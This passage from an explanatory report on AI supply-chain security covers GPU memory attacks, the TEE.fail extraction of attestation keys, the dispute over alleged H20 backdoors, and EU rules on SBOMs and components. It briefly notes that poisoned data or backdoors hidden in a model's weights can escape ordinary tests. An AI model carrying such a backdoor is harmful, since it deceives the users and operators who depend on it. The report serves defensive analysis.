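NVIDIA's new guidance reached many research computing sites through OSG (2026), a network that pools computers for scientists. The guidance recommends keeping ECC on but no longer treats it as sufficient. It also recommends turning on the IOMMU, a hardware filter that limits which parts of the host's memory the GPU can reach. NVIDIA says this can block or greatly limit a takeover of the host. GPUThor got past the filter with a three-bit error, but found only one such error on the A6000 with ECC on, so the filter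 still makes the attack much harder.

A driver update cannot fully repair the fault. The Next Web reports that, according to the researchers, a complete fix requires stronger protection in future memory chips. Until then, the safest course is not to share a GPU with strangers, which costs more because the customer pays for a whole card even when it is partly idle.

### How a chip proves what it is running

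The company also has to trust the cloud provider, whose staff can open the machine. Smith and Ingram describe an earlier attack in which someone with physical access copied an entire model from the unencrypted traffic between a computer's processor and its GPU. Some newer processors and GPUs offer confidential computing, which encrypts data in use and is meant to prevent even the machine's owner from reading it.

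A remote customer cannot see whether this protection is on, so they check it through a process called attestation. The maker puts a secret signing key in each chip at the factory and issues a certificate for it. When the machine starts, the chip computes hashes of the firmware and other software it loads. The customer sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the hashes. The customer then checks the signature against the maker's certificate and the hashes against a list of approved versions. The random number stops a dishonest provider from replaying an old reply.

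The method depends on the signing key staying secret. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted such keys from Intel processors. Using less than $1,000 of equipment, they placed a home-made device between the processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. Because the encryption always turned the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text, the researchers could work out the signing key by looking for repeats.

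With the key, they could sign false reports that passed inspection. They also bypassed NVIDIA's confidential computing, which relies on a protected processor alongside the GPU, so a customer's AI work could have run unprotected while the reports showed it as protected. They did not extract the secret keys of NVIDIA's GPUs.

Intel and AMD, whose processors the attack also affected, replied that their products are not designed to withstand physical attacks of this kind. That position is reasonable for a company that keeps its own machines locked away, but much less reassuring for a customer who bought confidential computing because another company controls the hardware. Attestation is still useful against remote intruders and careless administrators, but a customer who distrusts the provider also needs to know who has physical access to the machines.

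An accurate report does not rule out flaws in the approved firmware, just as a valid signature does not rule out flaws in a software release. The chip also cannot verify its own circuits. If someone had added a malicious circuit (a hardware Trojan) at the factory, all the hashes would still match.

### China's questions about the H20

This last problem became a diplomatic dispute in 2025. NVIDIA had designed the H20 chip for China, with less computing power than its best chips, to comply with US export limits. The US government blocked sales in April and allowed them again in July. On 31 July, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20 and to supply documents.

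The regulator pointed to calls in the US Congress for exported chips to report their location, and to claims by American AI experts that NVIDIA already had the technology to track its chips and shut them down remotely. It published no technical evidence that the H20 contained either function. NVIDIA denied that its chips had any backdoor that would let someone control them remotely. A few days later, its security chief, David Reber, argued that a secret switch would help hackers and that governments should not require one.

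Both sides had other interests. China wanted its companies to buy more Chinese chips, and NVIDIA wanted to keep a large market. The congressional proposals explain why the regulator might worry about future chips, but they are weak evidence about the H20. Lawmakers would have little need to demand a feature they knew the chips already had.

One such proposal, the Chip Security Act, called for advanced chips to have a way to verify their location before they are exported. Its supporters wanted to catch smuggling and argued that a chip can report its location without giving anyone the power to turn it off. NVIDIA objected to controls that the owner cannot remove. In December 2025 it announced optional software that lets data-centre owners monitor their GPUs, including their location.

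A check on a chip's location can use the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot make the signal travel faster. The method fails if the smuggler extracts the signing key, as the TEE.fail researchers did with Intel's, because another machine near the server could then answer for the chip.

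A Chinese buyer would have few good ways to check an H20 for a backdoor. The chip has tens of billions of transistors. A laboratory can strip it layer by layer and photograph it, but this destroys the chip and does not prove that the next one is the same. Ordinary tests would miss a circuit that activates only on a secret signal, much as they miss a backdoor in a model's weights. Documents from NVIDIA would describe the intended design, but the buyer would still have to trust that the factory followed it. NVIDIA has a similar problem because other companies manufacture its chips.

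It is easier to limit what a hidden function could do. A remote command has to reach the chip, so a buyer can cut the machines off from the internet and inspect the few connections that remain. This would block most remote tracking and control, but it would not stop a circuit set to fail on a certain date.

### Who keeps track of the whole chain

The chatbot's five layers also add up to more risk than any one of them. If each has an independent 2% chance of compromise in a year, the chance that at least one is compromised is:

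1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%

Making one layer perfectly secure would lower this only to 7.8%. The company therefore has to manage all five layers, which it can't do with a single list or routine.

Software teams and hardware teams usually keep separate inventories. A software bill of materials, which EU law will require from many manufacturers, can list the toolkit's version but doesn't have to show the GPU's memory type. After GPUThor, OSG told its sites to check the memory type. Some sites had used A10 and RTX 2080 Ti cards, which have the same general type of memory as the vulnerable models, although NVIDIA had not confirmed that either card was vulnerable. A site that knew only that it had "NVIDIA GPUs" could not tell whether the warning applied.

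Repairs also arrive at very different speeds, and for some flaws they never arrive.

| Problem | Reported to NVIDIA | What users received |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | 1 September 2024 | A partial repair after 25 days, the rest in early 2025 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | 17 May 2025 | A security bulletin and a repair by 15 July 2025 |
| GPUHammer | 15 January 2025 | Advice in July 2025 to turn on ECC |
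| GPUThor | 29 April 2026 | Advice in August 2026 to add further defences |

Responsibility is often unclear, because a fault in one company's layer can look like a fault in another's. Anthropic, for example, had to trace bad answers from Claude to a bug in Google's compiler. GPUThor could cause similar confusion. After repeated memory errors, an NVIDIA card reports itself as defective and eligible for replacement, and the researchers could bring an A6000 to that point within 18 hours. A cloud provider might send the card back to NVIDIA without suspecting that a customer had damaged it. The provider has a better chance of noticing the attack if it compares error counts with records of who was using each card, but the GPU's counter of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

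An unpatchable flaw lasts as long as the card, which the owner may want to use or resell for years. A vulnerable card can still be safe for a single trusted customer, so a provider could move such cards from shared services to private ones. The provider would need to know which cards it has and tell customers when a cheaper offer puts them on a shared card.

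## The EU Cyber Resilience Act: legal duties for components made by others

Companies that sell software have rarely had a legal duty to know which components it contains. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) creates that duty for much of the software and hardware sold in the EU. An insecure component can harm people who did not choose it, and the Act places more of the responsibility for that harm on the seller.

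The Act applies to software and hardware products that can connect to a device or network. The manufacturer is whoever markets the product under its own name, even if others wrote nearly all the code.

### Checking other people's components

Manufacturers must exercise "due diligence" when they use third-party components, so that the components do not compromise the product's security. This duty covers free open-source components, even those whose maintainers have no duties under the Act. Riskier components need more care. The Act's preamble suggests that manufacturers use one or more of four checks. The table applies these checks to LiteLLM 1.82.7, one of the malicious releases of March 2026, on the morning it appeared.

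| Suggested check | Result for LiteLLM 1.82.7 |
|---|---|
| Does it carry the CE marking, the maker's declaration that it meets EU rules? | No, but free software rarely will |
| Does it receive regular security updates? | Yes |
| Do public databases list any flaws in it? | Nothing yet about the malicious code |
| Does it pass additional security tests? | A comparison with the public source code would have exposed it |

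A manufacturer could have made the first three checks, found nothing alarming and shipped the malware. Those checks are better at catching accidental flaws in neglected components.

After the sale, the manufacturer must continue to handle flaws in the whole product, components included, for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. If a maintainer abandons a library two years into a five-year support period, the manufacturer has to repair or replace it during the remaining three. This is easier with an open-source library than with a closed component, so a manufacturer that buys closed components needs supply contracts that last as long as its own support period.

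A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must also report it to the maker or maintainer and share the code for any fix it writes. Without this rule, a company could repair its own copy and leave every other user exposed. A report with a fix saves the maintainer work, but a thousand manufacturers could report the same flaw, and many maintainers already have a backlog of flaws found by AI scanners. The Act does not oblige maintainers to accept a fix.

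### Volunteers, stewards and exemptions

People who publish open-source software without making money from it have no duties under the Act, nor do those who contribute code to someone else's project. In July 2026, the European Commission adopted non-binding guidance on how it interprets the Act in such cases. *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, explains that a donation link does not make a project commercial unless the donation is in effect the price of using the software.

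The Act sets lighter duties for open-source stewards. These are organisations, such as some foundations, that give lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use. A steward must have a written security policy, cooperate with the authorities and, to the extent that it is involved in development, report flaws that attackers are exploiting. It cannot be fined for breaking these rules.

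A company that sells one version of a program and gives away a nearly identical one is the manufacturer of the paid version, but has only a steward's duties for the free one. This probably applies to LiteLLM, which has both a free edition and paying customers. An individual who gives software away has no duties for the free version. Registries such as PyPI and Hugging Face do not become sellers just by hosting other people's packages.

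The Act does not cover medical devices, cars, certified aviation products and ships' equipment, which have their own rules, or products made solely for defence. It also does not apply to the leave-policy chatbot if the company uses it only internally, because nobody is supplying it to the market.

Small firms get no general exemption, according to Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements*, but the authorities cannot fine them for missing the first reporting deadline. For larger firms, the most serious breaches carry fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

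### Reporting since September 2026

| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 11 June 2026 | Rules for the bodies that assess products |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers' duty to report exploited flaws and severe incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | All other duties, including checks on components, SBOMs and stewards' duties |

Products on the market before December 2027 must meet the security requirements only if someone substantially modifies them after that date. The reporting duty already applies to them.

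Suppose a company sells an installed program in the EU and learns at 13:00 on 21 October 2026 that its latest version contains a malicious LiteLLM release published that day. Malicious code in a product counts as a severe incident, so the company must send an early warning by 13:00 on 22 October, a fuller notification by 13:00 on 24 October, and a final report within a month of that notification. It must also tell the affected users. LiteLLM's developer would probably have no duty to report the infection of its free edition, because the duties of open-source software stewards start only in December 2027.

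The reporting period starts when the manufacturer is reasonably certain of the event, according to Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report*. Manufacturers do not have to report a newly discovered flaw to the authorities unless there is evidence that attackers have used it. This keeps the authorities from being overwhelmed by reports of the thousands of flaws that AI scanners now find.

The reporting system has little track record so far. ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, opened the reporting platform on the day the duty began. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that the platform launched in English only and without an API, so companies have to type each notification into a web form. A company that picks the wrong national response team may have to submit its report again. ENISA's first report on trends and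 the Commission's review of the platform are both due by September 2028.

The December 2027 date was unchanged in September 2026. The main additions to the Act have been the guidance and a set of detailed rules on when a national team may delay sharing a report with other countries. Such a delay can keep details of an unrepaired flaw from spreading. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page dates the rules to December 2025.

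### One product under two laws

Suppose the company sells its chatbot to other employers in the EU. Their staff install an app that sends questions to the company's server. The server uses the free LiteLLM library and runs an open-weight model on a rented GPU.

The Act covers the company's server software as well as the app, because the app cannot answer questions without it. If customers used the same chatbot through a web page and installed nothing, the Act would not apply. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard draws this distinction in its summary of the guidance. The libraries and the danger to users' data could be identical in both cases. Another EU law, the NIS2 Directive, covers the security of medium-sized and large cloud companies, but a small company that offers only a website could fall outside both laws.

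A chatbot about parental leave is unlikely to count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, but a system that ranks job applicants does. If the company adapted its chatbot to rank applicants, it would become the provider of a high-risk system, with the main legal responsibility for it. Article 25 would then require the company and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the suppliers will give.

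| Part of the product | Cyber Resilience Act | Article 25 of the AI Act, for the high-risk version |
|---|---|---|
| App and the company's server software | Covered | The company is responsible as provider |
| LiteLLM | The company must check it and deal with its flaws | No written agreement needed for free, open-source tools |
| Open-weight model | Unclear for the weights, clearer for any code that comes with them | Written agreement needed if it is a general-purpose model |
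| Rented GPU | The cloud service is outside the product | Written agreement probably needed |

The uncertainty about the model comes from the Cyber Resilience Act's definition of software as "computer code". A Python file that loads the model clearly fits, but the weights are only numbers. The duty to check components may therefore cover code hidden in a download but not behaviour hidden in its weights. The company would still be unwise to ignore the weights, because it must assess the security risks of the whole product. For high-risk AI systems, the Act's preamble includes data poisoning among those risks. The Commission has indicated it may issue separate guidance on how the two laws fit together.

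Article 25 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have written agreements with their component suppliers, looks hard to apply to open-weight models. Its exemption for free, open-source components does not cover general-purpose AI models, yet a company that downloads one usually just accepts a standard licence. The model's maker may not know the company exists and has little reason to negotiate with it.

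As the chip's maker, NVIDIA will also have to handle flaws in the card and firmware of any GPU it sells in the EU after December 2027. That duty doesn't cover cards sold earlier unless someone substantially modifies them, so the Act will do little for owners of the older cards that GPUThor can attack. Neither law gives a company the right to keep using a model after its supplier withdraws it.

### What a software bill of materials can answer

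The Act requires every manufacturer to draw up a software bill of materials (SBOM) in a common machine-readable format. The two main formats are SPDX and CycloneDX. A typical entry gives the component's name, version and supplier, an identifier that distinguishes it from similarly named packages, and often its hash and licence. The SBOM also records which components depend on which others, who created the SBOM, and when.

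Suppose a company sells 60 products and learns that LiteLLM 1.82.7 is malicious. If it has a complete SBOM for every release, it can find the products that contain that version within minutes, using one search. Otherwise, it has to ask 60 teams, and a team may not know the answer if another library included LiteLLM as a dependency.

The legal minimum may not be enough for this search, because an SBOM only has to cover "top-level dependencies", the components that the product uses directly. In the 48 projects that Cesarano and Monperrus measured, transitive dependencies far outnumber direct ones, so a minimal SBOM could leave out most packages. It could also miss LiteLLM, which many victims of the March attack may have received as a transitive dependency.

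SBOMs can also be wrong. *On the Correctness of Metadata-Based SBOM Generation* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested four popular SBOM tools on 7,876 open-source projects. All four omitted dependencies, and their lists disagreed with one another. One difficulty is that a project's files may specify only a range of versions. A tool that reads "LiteLLM 1.80 or later" cannot determine whether the finished product contains 1.82.6 or the malicious 1.82.7. A manufacturer gets a better list by scanning the packages it installed or by using a lockfile.

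Even a complete SBOM of the finished product omits the tools that built it. The attackers who compromised LiteLLM got in through a security scanner in its build pipeline, and the malicious Axios release ran in the process that signed OpenAI's apps. Neither tool had to be part of the product. A company needs a separate inventory of its build tools to find such compromises.

An SBOM can list a model's file and its hash, but neither shows whether the training data was poisoned. An AI bill of materials would add the training datasets, the model the developer started from and the training settings. SPDX and CycloneDX already have fields for some of this, and in 2025 cyber security agencies from the G7 countries outlined a shared approach. In October 2025, the Australian Signals Directorate described such lists as still emerging. A company could use them to find which models used a dataset that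 later proved to be poisoned, but it could not tell from a dataset's name that 250 of the documents in it were malicious.

### LAION-5B: a dataset whose models nobody could list

LAION-5B is a dataset that matches five billion images with text. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory found that it contained child sexual abuse material, 1,008 instances in all. Developers had used the dataset to train Stable Diffusion and other popular image generators. The observatory recommended withdrawing models trained on it and stopping their distribution where feasible. But as Cesarano and Monperrus explain, nobody could automatically find all of those models, because no software linked the dataset to them.

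Models derived from other models made the search especially hard. Anyone can fine-tune a downloaded model, merge its weights with those of another, or train a smaller model to imitate it. Each step produces a file with a new hash, so searching for the original's hash finds only exact copies. A merged model has several parents, any of which could have been trained on LAION-5B. Ordinary build records fit these models poorly because they are designed for files made from known inputs by a repeatable process.

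An AI bill of materials describes one model, and tracing works only if each list points correctly to the one before it. Suppose a company's model is four steps away from a tainted dataset, and developers record each step correctly 80% of the time. The chance that the company can follow the trail all the way back is:

0.8⁴ = 41%

The company would miss the connection more often than not, even though most developers had done their part.

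Cesarano and Monperrus propose signed statements that developers could pass along the supply chain with each model. A developer could state that a model did not use the LAION-5B dataset without revealing what it did use. The signature would show who made the statement, but not whether it was true. Developers have reasons for secrecy. Their training methods may be trade secrets, their data licences may forbid disclosure, and an accurate list of their training data may expose them to lawsuits. For the same reasons, Cesarano and Monperrus expect that regulation or contracts will have to make some disclosure compulsory.

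The AI Act already requires makers of general-purpose models, including open-weight ones, to publish a summary of their training content. The summary could reveal that an original model used a known dataset, but it would not list the models derived from that model.

### The United States, the United Kingdom and Australia

The United States has relied mainly on the government's power as a buyer. An executive order promoted SBOMs in 2021, and in 2022 the White House budget office told federal agencies to collect signed forms from software suppliers attesting that they followed secure development practices. The office withdrew that instruction in January 2026, arguing that the process was burdensome and put compliance ahead of real security. Each agency now decides what to require based on the risk, and may still ask for the form or an SBOM.

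This lets an agency concentrate on software that matters, such as a gateway that holds all its credentials. But a supplier may now face different demands from different agencies, and an agency with few security staff may ask for very little. The rule never covered companies that sell only to private customers.

The United Kingdom relies on guidance, according to Beykou's commentary for RUSI. The National Cyber Security Centre publishes principles for overseeing suppliers, and a government code of practice sets expectations for software vendors. Beykou recommends voluntary standards for low-risk uses and firmer requirements for defence and critical infrastructure. Existing rules in those fields often do not cover the outside models and online services that AI systems use, so Beykou wants those rules to apply further up the supply chain.

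Guidance works best when buyers can punish careless suppliers. In the small survey by Plexal and GCSCC, 28% of participants said their organisations had changed vendors because of problems with trust or compliance, which suggests that some buyers do act. But most participants lacked a full view of their AI supply chain, so they could not object to components they did not know about.

Australia's guidance covers several things outside the EU Act's definition of a product. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to identify their suppliers' subcontractors, ask about AI features added to software they already use, and write security duties into contracts. For AI hardware, it recommends accepting only signed drivers and firmware. This is sensible advice for a company that rents GPUs, but the company needs a cloud provider that will agree to it.

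### Cost, volunteers and paperwork

Companies object to the cost, and small ones have the strongest case. Suppose the checks and documents for one product cost €100,000 a year. A manufacturer with 50,000 customers pays €2 per customer, while one with 500 pays €200. The Act allows small firms to use simpler documentation, but they still have to do the checks.

Overlapping rules add to compliance costs. *Cybersecurity Simplification Strategy*, a news report on the guidance, describes growing complaints from industry about the number of EU digital laws. A single attack may require separate reports under the Cyber Resilience Act, data protection law and NIS2. Using one form for all three would reduce the work without weakening any duties.

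The law is meant to impose some extra cost on sellers, who previously left much of the damage to others. No one can say whether the benefit is large enough to justify that cost before the main duties begin. The Commission's first full evaluation is due in December 2030.

Open-source developers worry that the Act will burden volunteer maintainers even though the legal duty lies with manufacturers. A maintainer may receive long questionnaires from hundreds of manufacturers that have to show due diligence. The maintainer can ignore them, but may then lose users who want reassurance.

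The Act offers a partial remedy by letting the Commission set up voluntary security assessments for open-source software, which the software's users can start and pay for. If 200 manufacturers shared the cost of a €20,000 assessment, each would pay €100 and the maintainer would have only one set of questions to answer. Some manufacturers would wait for the others to pay, since they would benefit either way.

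The most serious objection is that companies will produce documents without making their products safer. A manufacturer could have kept an accurate SBOM, checked LiteLLM's update history and still installed the malicious release within minutes of its publication. Waiting before installing new releases would have protected the manufacturer better than either the SBOM or the check.

Once someone has discovered the attack, the SBOM can be used to check whether a product contains the affected component. Speed matters because stolen credentials are less useful to the attacker if their owner revokes them the same day. But the Act does not require manufacturers to publish their SBOMs, so a customer may have to wait for the manufacturer's warning. A buyer that wants to check for itself should ask for a contract that requires an updated SBOM with each release, covering all transitive dependencies.
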